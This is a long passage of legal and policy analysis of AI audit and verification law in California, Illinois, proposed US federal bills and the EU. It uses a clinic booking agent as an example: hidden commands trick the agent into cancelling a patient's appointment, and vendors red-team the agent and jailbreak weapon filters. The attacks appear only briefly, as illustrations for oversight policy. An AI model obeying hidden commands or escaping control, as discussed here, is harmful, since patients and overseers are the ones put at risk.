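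Suppose the clinic's manager, without mentioning any statute, pays a vendor to attack the new booking agent for a week and report which attacks work. That test is probably outside the definition, because the vendor records what the agent does but doesn't judge any control that state law makes necessary. It may not even be an audit. The act doesn't define the word, but an audit ordinarily compares something with stated criteria, and this vendor has none.

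If the manager instead asks whether the clinic's safeguards are good enough to meet its duty under California law to keep medical information confidential, the vendor's work looks much more like a covered AI audit. The vendor still sends the same messages to try to make the agent reveal a stranger's appointments, but it is now assessing a control that the clinic arguably needs to comply with state law.

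Developers of the most advanced models could face the same problem under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a framework promises a filter against requests for help with biological weapons, a jailbreak test commissioned to show that the developer is keeping its promise is probably covered. The same test is probably not covered if the developer's researchers order it to improve the filter.

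The history of the definition suggests that voluntary tests are not exempt. In the 2025 bill, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, a covered audit was one conducted under a state statute that required an independent audit. By July 2026, according to the same committee's analysis of SB 813, California had not enacted any such requirement for AI, so the register would have had no audits to cover when it opened. The new definition depends on what the auditor assesses, whether or not a law requires the audit. SB 813 uses the same definition and states that nobody has to undergo a covered AI audit to develop or deploy AI in California, which would be odd if all covered audits were compulsory.

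"Necessary" is harder to interpret. Many laws require reasonable steps and let the company choose them. Under those laws, a strict reading of the definition would exclude most individual controls, because the company could have complied in some other way. A looser reading, which would include any control that a company relies on to comply, seems closer to the act's purpose, since the strict one would again leave the register empty. AB 1405 lets the agency make regulations, and it would be wise to settle the point before 2029.

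The definition also expands as California passes more laws. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced more on 30 September. One requires developers of tools that help doctors make clinical decisions to take reasonable steps to limit any bias they know about or could predict. Another bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss people. An outside review of a hospital supplier's bias checks, or of an employer's process for human review, could therefore become a covered audit, even though neither law was written with AI auditors in mind.

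Taken literally, the ban applies even to a company's internal audit team, because it forbids any "person" from conducting a covered audit without registering. Such a team could hardly register, since the act defines an AI auditor as somebody who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, and an internal team isn't independent of its employer. The agency will presumably interpret the ban as covering only outside auditors.

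California regulates the people who check whether controls satisfy the law, but not most ordinary red-teaming. A vendor whose clients will show its reports to a regulator as proof of compliance should plan to register. It can't safely avoid this by calling the work "testing" in the contract if everyone involved knows what the report is for. A firm that only attacks systems and reports what happened can probably operate without registering, regardless of the quality of its work.

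### Vendors that sell defences and tests

Many security vendors would like to sell defenses to developers and also test those developers' models. A vendor might sell the clinic's developer a filter that blocks hidden commands, then offer to test how well the model resists them. AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from conducting a covered audit that requires it to evaluate its own work, including anything it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client.

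The vendor can't do a covered audit that includes its own filter. If the audit covers something else, such as how the developer reports incidents, the own-work rule doesn't apply, but the rule on relationships might. It bars an auditor from acting where it has a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and a large annual contract for filters could be one. The vendor also couldn't safely rely on moving its testers into a sister company to avoid these restrictions. AB 1405 doesn't mention sister companies, but a common owner with money at stake is the kind of interest the relationship rule describes.

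The rule also affects vendors that sell no defences, because its list of what counts as an auditor's own work includes an "assessment". Suppose a vendor red-teams a model in spring, and the developer relies on the results to show that it followed its safety framework. In autumn, the developer needs an audit of whether it did so. The spring test is now part of the evidence, so the vendor that ran it would be auditing its own work. A developer that expects to need a covered audit should use different firms for testing and auditing.

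The rule is less clear about help with repairs. The auditor's report must describe measures to fix each deficiency, where appropriate, so advice alone can't disqualify the auditor the next year. Writing the code for a new filter surely would. A lot of ordinary consulting falls between the two, such as drafting the agent's instructions or choosing its settings, and whether it is allowed will depend on how "materially" is interpreted.

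None of this applies outside covered audits, so a vendor may still sell the clinic both a filter and a favourable test of it in other cases. The clinic would have to spot the conflict of interest itself.

### An audit as evidence

SB 813 expressly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit. AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require developers to find one. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore easy to misread. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) pointed out that Illinois has gone further, with a July 2026 law that requires annual outside audits of major frontier developers.

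SB 813 also replaces the abandoned defence and presumption of 2025 with a rule for lawsuits claiming that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system caused harm. If an audit followed a standard identified under the act, the fact that it took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The patient whose urgent appointment disappeared could sue the model's developer, a contractor that retrained the model on medical conversations, and the clinic that used it. The rule covers all three. The developer can tell the jury about its audit, but the judge can't dismiss the claim just because the audit took place. The patient can argue that the auditor never looked at hidden commands. The clinic can also cite the developer's audit, but this will do little to excuse the clinic if the problem lay in its own instructions to the agent, which the auditor never saw.

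Courts could already hear such evidence, so the practical change is modest. The rule should make it harder for either side to argue that an audit is irrelevant or that it settles the case. It came from the Assembly committee's amendments of July 2026, which required the audit to be "on the system or model" and to follow a standard published under the act. The enacted text omits the reference to the system or model. A defendant might try to rely on an audit of something else, perhaps an older version, though a sensible court would give it little weight.

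It is also uncertain when the rule will first apply to an audit. It covers only audits that follow a standard identified under SB 813, and the agency has until 2028 to identify one. Until it does, and for audits that follow any other standard, the ordinary rules of evidence apply.

SB 813 also doesn't make a company liable solely because it failed to meet a standard. The patient must still prove carelessness and harm, though she can use the failure as part of her case. The ten-year records under AB 1405 could help her a good deal. If she obtains the developer's audit report through the court, she will see the deficiencies, the repairs the auditor suggested and what the auditor didn't check. A developer that commissioned a thorough audit and ignored it could be worse off in court than one that commissioned none. That may discourage some developers from commissioning audits, which is a drawback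 in a voluntary system, but the alternative would be to let companies hide warnings they had paid for.

### Who supported the laws

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known developers of advanced models, supported both bills. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, citing Politico, reported that Anthropic had endorsed them in August. OpenAI endorsed them on the day of the signing. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that OpenAI would prefer federal rules for independent technical assessments, with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He wrote that without federal rules, California could help set the rules for a national system. He added that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of that week's bills in the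 past, and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI's capabilities.

A developer gives up little by supporting a voluntary scheme, so these endorsements are weak evidence that the laws will be demanding. Both companies have asked for more elsewhere. In June 2026, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic proposed that developers of advanced systems should have to engage an independent evaluator, show it unredacted risk reports, give it access to their most capable models and let it publish a review. Neither California law gives an auditor any right of access or publication.

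The Business Software Alliance, whose members sell software to other companies, opposed both bills. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it objected that California would have its own regime for AI audits and standards while national and international standards were still developing, and that companies could face different rules in different places. The Business Software Alliance (2025) had already opposed AB 1405 in an August 2025 letter to the state senate, when the bill covered only audits required by statute.

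The California Chamber of Commerce took the position "oppose unless amended" on the June 2026 version of SB 813. It argued that no seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also objected that it was unclear whether the commission's standards would be advice or closer to regulation, and whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure. The enacted law addresses the first complaint by replacing the commission with working groups and existing standards. The second complaint is only partly resolved, because regulations under AB 1405 must follow the normal procedure, but SB 813 doesn't mention it for the IVO criteria.

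The Chamber had also joined TechNet and two other trade groups in a letter opposing AB 1405 that described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent". The groups wanted auditors to be legally accountable for misconduct, follow clear standards and keep clients' information confidential. The enacted law partly meets the first demand because auditors can be removed from the register. The 2025 text limited when an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information, but the enacted text has no such rule. A developer will therefore need to put disclosure limits in the contract before showing an auditor its model's weak points.

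The complaint about clashing rules is fair, and it will become more serious if other states write their own. SB 813 partly addresses this. It requires the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and avoid duplicate work, including by accepting reports that companies prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. A developer that has already paid for an audit in Illinois might then be able to use the same report in California.

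## Illinois: a duty to hire an independent auditor

Illinois is the first American state to make AI developers hire an outside auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, the largest developers must do so every year from 2028. The vote was 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

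California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of the same size but do not require an audit. They require a developer to describe how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a "self-described policy commitment". New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence.

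The Illinois duty applies to a "large frontier developer". Such a developer must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its parent companies and subsidiaries. The clinic with the booking agent is far below both thresholds. A large hospital group that retrains somebody else's frontier model is a less obvious case, because the count of operations includes the original training run. The group is probably not covered, since the act defines a frontier developer as somebody who uses that much computing power to train a model, but its lawyers would want to check.

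The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its duty would begin on 1 April. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers hold a trial audit before then.

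### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new model. The developer must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally. It must not make misleading statements about its safety work.

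The act requires a narrower audit than Levi and colleagues describe. They say it covers all the developer's obligations under the act, but the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in sections the audit does not have to cover. An auditor would therefore examine whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but not necessarily whether it reported incidents to the state on time.

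A single incident counts as "catastrophic" only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

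Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have outside specialists attack the filter that blocks requests about biological weapons before each release, and to delay the release if more than one attack in a hundred succeeds. The auditor doesn't have to attack the filter itself, but it can find out whether the specialists did the work, what they found and who approved the release. If three attacks in a hundred succeeded and the developer released the model anyway, the auditor should report it. But if the framework had allowed thirty in a hundred, the developer would have kept its promise.

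The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the law, calls this a relatively modest audit because nobody has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. It also points out that some developers promise only that they "may" consult outside experts, which an auditor can't meaningfully check.

A few developers had already promised something similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to annual external audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic had committed to roughly annual reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but not of the results of those procedures. OpenAI had promised outside stress tests of its safeguards but not an audit of its framework, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not committed to independent audits. For Anthropic, the act mainly turns a promise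 into a legal duty and makes the audit findings public, while the change is greater for developers that had promised no such audit.

### Who can do the audit

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify without such experts on its permanent staff. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

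Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The Illinois act does not define "financial interest". The term can't include the audit fee, which the act expressly allows, but it might include a large contract to red-team the same developer's models. California will bar registered auditors from reviewing their own earlier tests. Illinois has no such rule, so a vendor that tested a model in spring could perhaps audit its developer in autumn.

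Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the act disqualifies many specialist evaluation labs because they have research relationships with developers. That reading seems too broad. A lab that works closely with a developer may well lack independence, but the relationship is hard to call a financial interest if it involves no money or shares.

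*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many individual experts own equity in frontier AI companies. Excluding them all might leave too few qualified auditors, but including them without safeguards would create conflicts of interest. The Illinois act appears to apply its ban to the audit firm and require only disclosure for the firm's staff, since the report must list everyone involved and any conflicts of interest. If so, an expert with shares in the developer could work on the audit, and readers of the report would have to decide how much that mattered.

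Once hired, the auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. Some secrecy is sensible, but an auditor without notes will have trouble defending its conclusions a year later. The act also leaves unclear who decides what is reasonably necessary and whether "materials" includes the model itself.

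### What the public and the state see

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and any recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough power;
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
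- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and a summary on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

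The state may therefore see no more of the report than the public does. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials can request only a redacted version. But the Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted reports held by officials from the state's freedom of information law, so it presumably expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

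The act also leaves it to the developer to write the summary, so a company with serious deviations from its framework could first list what it did well. Leaving out the deviations would be risky, because the act forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### After a bad report

A bad report is not itself a violation, and the developer has no duty to follow the auditor's recommendations, but the conduct the report describes may be a violation. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or makes a misleading statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

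A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so the fine alone probably won't stop a valuable release. Bad publicity and lawsuits may matter more. Cooley (2026), a law firm, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. It advises developers to consider the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A developer can also reduce its risk by promising less in its framework, which would defeat much of the law's purpose.

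The act gives private parties no right to sue over a violation, so a patient can't sue a developer just because it skipped an audit. She can still sue for negligence if the developer's model injured her, because the act preserves all existing duties and remedies, and she could offer a bad audit report as evidence. The developer could offer a good report, but the act does not make it a defence or a presumption of care. The California drafts of 2025 would have given certificates that legal effect. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that New York's law also expressly rules out private suits. California's SB 53 has no such express bar, and it lets employees responsible for safety sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting dangers.

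### Nobody approves the auditor

No public body accredits, licenses or registers the auditors. The emergency management agency will publish a list of developers that have filed the required disclosures, but no list of auditors like the one California's AB 1405 will create. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and can switch to a different one the next year. If it hired an obviously incompetent firm, the Attorney General could argue that it had not obtained the audit the act requires. That check would come after the audit, and any penalty would fall on the developer, because the act has none for careless auditors.

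NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told legislators in May that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". It wanted legislators to remove the audit requirement, or at least delay it until the state had studied whether the auditors and standards could exist. Some of its other objections concern provisions that are not in the signed act, such as a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable" catastrophic risk.

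NetChoice has a weaker case against an audit of whether a company did what it said it would do than it would have had against an audit of whether a model is safe. Its case against a safety audit would have been strong, since experts disagree about how to measure safety. Malackowski and Malackowski point out that large accounting firms already audit organisations against stated controls. Some specialist standards also exist, such as AEF-1, which *Frontier AI Auditing* describes as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation.

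There is a reasonable case for leaving out an accreditor for now. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. To license auditors first, the state would have had to write detailed requirements for a job that hardly anyone had done. The UK government rejected accreditation of AI assurance firms in 2025 for much the same reason. Because the statute sets only a few criteria, accounting firms can hire safety experts, evaluation labs can hire auditors, and the state can see which works better. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights adds that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law should itself encourage more firms to learn the work.

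The main argument against the arrangement is that developers have too much control over it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have limited what outside evaluators could see and given them very little time. It also warns of conflicts of interest when the developer pays. Illinois addresses the access problem on paper, but its auditors will have the same incentive to please a paying client as California's IVOs.

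Reputation may restrain some auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors with the big accounting firms and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company. But Arthur Andersen's reputation suffered after Enron's fraud came out, whereas a lax audit of catastrophic risk could go unnoticed for years if nothing terrible happened, especially if the developer had redacted the parts that would expose it.

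The statutory criteria are probably enough to start with, because the audit covers a fairly narrow question. They will be less adequate if buyers and courts begin to treat the reports as proof that a model is safe. Illinois could fairly easily reduce the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their auditors. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the act, and it could collect the audit fees the same way and choose the auditors itself.

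### What the clinic can learn from it

The clinic can read the published report for free, whereas a report under California's AB 1405 goes only to the client. The report shows whether the auditor thought the supplier had kept its safety promises and, unless redacted, where it had not. The clinic can use it to compare two developers before choosing one, or to ask its present supplier to explain a deviation. Akerman, a law firm, compares the act with federal securities law. Illinois requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge which models are good, on the principle of "buyer beware".

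The report will contain much less about the risks of the clinic's own agent. A hidden command that cancels one patient's urgent appointment is far below the act's threshold for catastrophe. The auditor will not have seen how the clinic set up the agent, and the clinic may be using a model that the developer released after the audit ended. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators' findings should not automatically carry over to a different workflow or group of users.

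If the patient sued, the clinic could mention that it had read the developer's report before buying. That might help show that it chose its supplier carefully, but it wouldn't show that the clinic had limited the agent's access or tested the agent against hidden commands. DLA Piper considers it an open question how much the public reports will affect businesses that build on audited models. Large customers will probably start asking for the reports, since they are easy to request, but these customers will still need to test their own systems.

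## Federal plans: the White House accord and licensed verifiers

No federal law makes an AI developer hire an outside auditor, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to do so in a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

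The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after its AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company must now do:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
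- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The full item on auditors in Stan's list is "Hire an external auditor". The list sets no deadline for finishing the audit or publishing its findings. The order of the dates also favours the developer, which can choose its auditor in December and then, in January, write the standards that the auditor will presumably apply.

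Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain if the White House insisted on accreditation, but her objection is a good one. The term "external auditor" can describe both a team of accountants and safety researchers given six months with a developer's incident records and the consultancy that designed the developer's controls, hired for a week. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the auditors' own work. Illinois already requires some of this by statute.

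The accord is voluntary, so the government can't fine a company for missing a deadline under it. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. Members of Congress have written two proposals that would go much further.

### A licence to verify

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first proposal on 4 June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft, meant to attract comments before anyone introduced a bill. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would require IVOs to get a federal licence from the Director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

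An applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe and check fixes, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Director could license the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan was adequate. Expert panels would advise on particular risks. Much of this, including the plan and most of the grounds for losing a licence, resembles the March 2025 version of California's SB 813. But the Director would set minimum requirements for all audits, which California's Attorney General would not have done under that version.

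The draft covers developers of the same size as the Illinois law does. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months. The Director could order extra audits, for instance after a serious incident or to check whether a second audit reaches the same result.

Unlike an Illinois auditor, the IVO would also have to decide whether the developer's promises are good enough. If a developer's framework tolerated 30 successful attacks in every 100 on its biological weapons filter, the IVO would have to judge whether that rate was acceptable. The draft defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

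This definition could allow a lot of risk. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year. If the developer expects the model to save 200 lives a year by speeding up drug research, a simple comparison favours releasing it with hardly any safeguards, even if a cheap filter would remove most of the danger. An IVO could refuse to reason this way, and the Director's rules might forbid it. The comparison also depends on a probability of disaster that nobody knows how to estimate and a figure for lives saved that would probably come from the developer.

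The draft deals better with outdated certificates. If a new capability or a change to the model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to tell the Director within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The developer would then have another seven days to respond, with the IVO's signed opinion on whether the response was adequate.

IVOs would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report any material limit on that access. Their reports would go to the Director and be exempt from the federal freedom of information law. The Director would publish only summaries of findings across developers, so the clinic with the booking agent would learn less about its supplier than it will from an Illinois report.

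### Penalties and immunity

A developer that failed to retain an IVO, refused it access, kept poor records or misled the Director could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so 90 days without an IVO could cost $90 million. In Illinois, even a repeat violation costs at most $3 million.

However, ignoring the IVO's advice isn't on the list of punishable violations. The developer would have to describe what it had done, "if any", about the recommended repairs, so it could truthfully answer that it had done nothing. The Director could make rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the draft doesn't specify whether these would bind developers or just IVOs. If an IVO decided that a developer's breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the US Attorney General within seven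 days.

The draft protects the IVO from lawsuits to an unusual extent. If an IVO carelessly approved a developer's safeguards and the model then helped somebody release a deadly virus, the victims' families could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct. They would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the Director's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. If the model instead carried out a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage to factories but hurt nobody, the factory owners couldn't sue the IVO at all.

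The drafters borrowed these rules from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. They left in a requirement that the plaintiff describe misconduct relating to the "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim, which makes no sense for an AI audit.

There is a serious argument for some protection, because a missed flaw could lead to claims many times larger than a small evaluation firm is worth, and firms might refuse the work or be unable to insure it. But an IVO has an incentive to please the client paying it, and the threat of a negligence claim would have been one of the few pressures to be strict. The remaining pressure would come from the Director, who would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. A cap on damages would have solved the insurance problem while still holding careless IVOs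 liable.

Developers would get no such protection. The draft preserves every remedy under state common law, including negligence, and gives an audit no stated effect in court. The patient whose appointment the agent cancelled could still sue the developer and the clinic. She could probably sue the IVO too, because its immunity covers only losses from catastrophic risks, but she would struggle to show that it owed her any duty.

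### What would happen to state laws

For three years, the draft would stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still apply general laws and regulate what happens after deployment. The draft would probably block the Illinois audit duty, at least where it concerns how developers build and test models. Illinois's requirement to publish a report with each new model might survive as a rule about deployment. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft leaves most deployers outside its direct scope, so the clinic would gain no federal duties and would remain subject to state ones.

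Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought this a poor exchange because the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The timetable lends some support to the complaint. State laws would be suspended from the first day, but developers would have a year to retain an IVO. The IVO scheme would itself expire three years after enactment, leaving time for about four rounds of audits. The draft also sets no deadline for the licensing rules, so developers could be required to retain an IVO before the Director had licensed any.

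### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. They developed it as part of the Great American AI Act framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill keeps the licensed IVOs, their immunity and the daily penalties, but changes much of the rest.

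| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must hire one | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
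| When the duty starts | One year after enactment | One year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its licence, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later |
| How often the IVO reports | Every six months | At least every six months |
| What the public sees | Summaries across developers | Each report, with redactions |
| State laws it would block | Those on model development, for three years | Those on developers' catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

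Developers in a lower tier, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework. The rules for that audit closely follow Illinois's, and the auditor wouldn't need a licence. The largest developers would need both the compliance audit and the IVO's assessment. This division is sensible because the government has more reason to approve the firm that judges whether safeguards are good enough than the one that audits compliance.

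The bill is also the first of these American proposals since California's 2025 drafts to give security vendors a clear role. An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, such as a red team that attacks the developer's filters. The IVO would list its subcontractors and their technical qualifications in its licence application, and would remain fully responsible for their work. The red team would not need its own licence, but would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. It would have reason to ask for protection in its contract, because the immunity clause mentions licensed IVOs but not their subcontractors.

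Another change would make it safer for an IVO to report that a model is dangerous. Under the June draft, an IVO could lose its licence because a client's model was dangerous, even if the IVO had reported the danger. The FRONTIER Act would let the IVO keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Defying the suspension could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A developer could still ignore the IVO's ordinary recommendations without a penalty.

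The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A state could argue that a law already in force isn't new, so Congress should specify in the text whether the clause covers existing laws. California's AB 1405 has a better chance of surviving, since most of its duties fall on auditors.

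Neither proposal is law. The June draft is still a draft, and Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* (2026) lists its licence requirement as under deliberation. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and records no vote. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

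### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers. AI companies have reportedly held talks about creating one. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to FINRA, which writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion usually puts a broker out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

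One advantage of a close copy of FINRA over IVOs is that developers couldn't switch to a more lenient body, just as brokers can't. A single body could also pay enough to attract people from the AI companies, which government agencies struggle to do. But the companies it regulated would supply its money and much of its expertise, and they might write rules that favored themselves and kept out smaller competitors.

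The constitutional objection is that such a body would hold public power without answering to the public. Voters can remove a president whose officials enforce the law badly, but they cannot remove a private company's board. Federal courts have therefore said that Congress may give a private body a role in regulation only if a government agency supervises it and makes the final decisions.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered how much supervision is enough. FINRA accused Alpine, a brokerage, of violating an earlier order and tried to expel it through a fast procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect at once, and although Alpine could then have asked the SEC to review it, it would probably have lost its business by that time. The court held that Alpine would likely succeed in arguing that this was unconstitutional, and barred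 FINRA from expelling it before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. It let the rest of FINRA's case continue and did not decide whether FINRA as a whole is lawful. One of the three judges would have stopped the case entirely.

Defenders of private regulators can reply that the ruling leaves most of their model intact if the agency's review comes early enough. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* partly supports them. It upheld a scheme in which a private company calculates the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions.

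Early review could delay the removal of a dangerous AI model. If the industry body found that a model was helping people build weapons, it would want the model off the market immediately, but a developer could cite *Alpine* to insist that a government agency review the decision first. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by giving the Secretary the power to suspend a model. Its IVOs would investigate, make recommendations and refer cases, while the Attorney General would sue for penalties and a court would impose them. The delegation objection is therefore much weaker against licensed IVOs than against a body that could ban a model itself.

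Agency reviewers also need enough expertise to judge the proposals they receive. An Under Secretary with few technical staff might approve whatever an IVO or standards body proposed, which would meet the formal requirement for review without serving its purpose. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the federal centre and let it charge fees to IVOs and large developers. This would at least have paid for staff able to challenge proposals.

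Virginia has ordered a study of how to license IVOs, due in November 2026, and Minnesota legislators have considered a bill on them. If the FRONTIER Act passed, neither state could require developers to obtain verification against catastrophic risks. Both could still set rules for businesses that use AI, such as a requirement that a clinic have its booking agent tested before patients use it.

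## The European Union: approved certifiers and duties that stay with the provider

Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, governments approve private certifiers to assess AI systems. The Act calls them notified bodies because the member state that approves one then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. Most developers will never need one, since the Act lets them assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves. A developer that does need a certificate can't sell its system without it, but the certificate gives the developer much less protection than it would have had under California's 2025 drafts. The developer keeps all its other duties, and the Act gives it no defence against lawsuits by injured people, which fall under other laws such as the Product Liability Directive.

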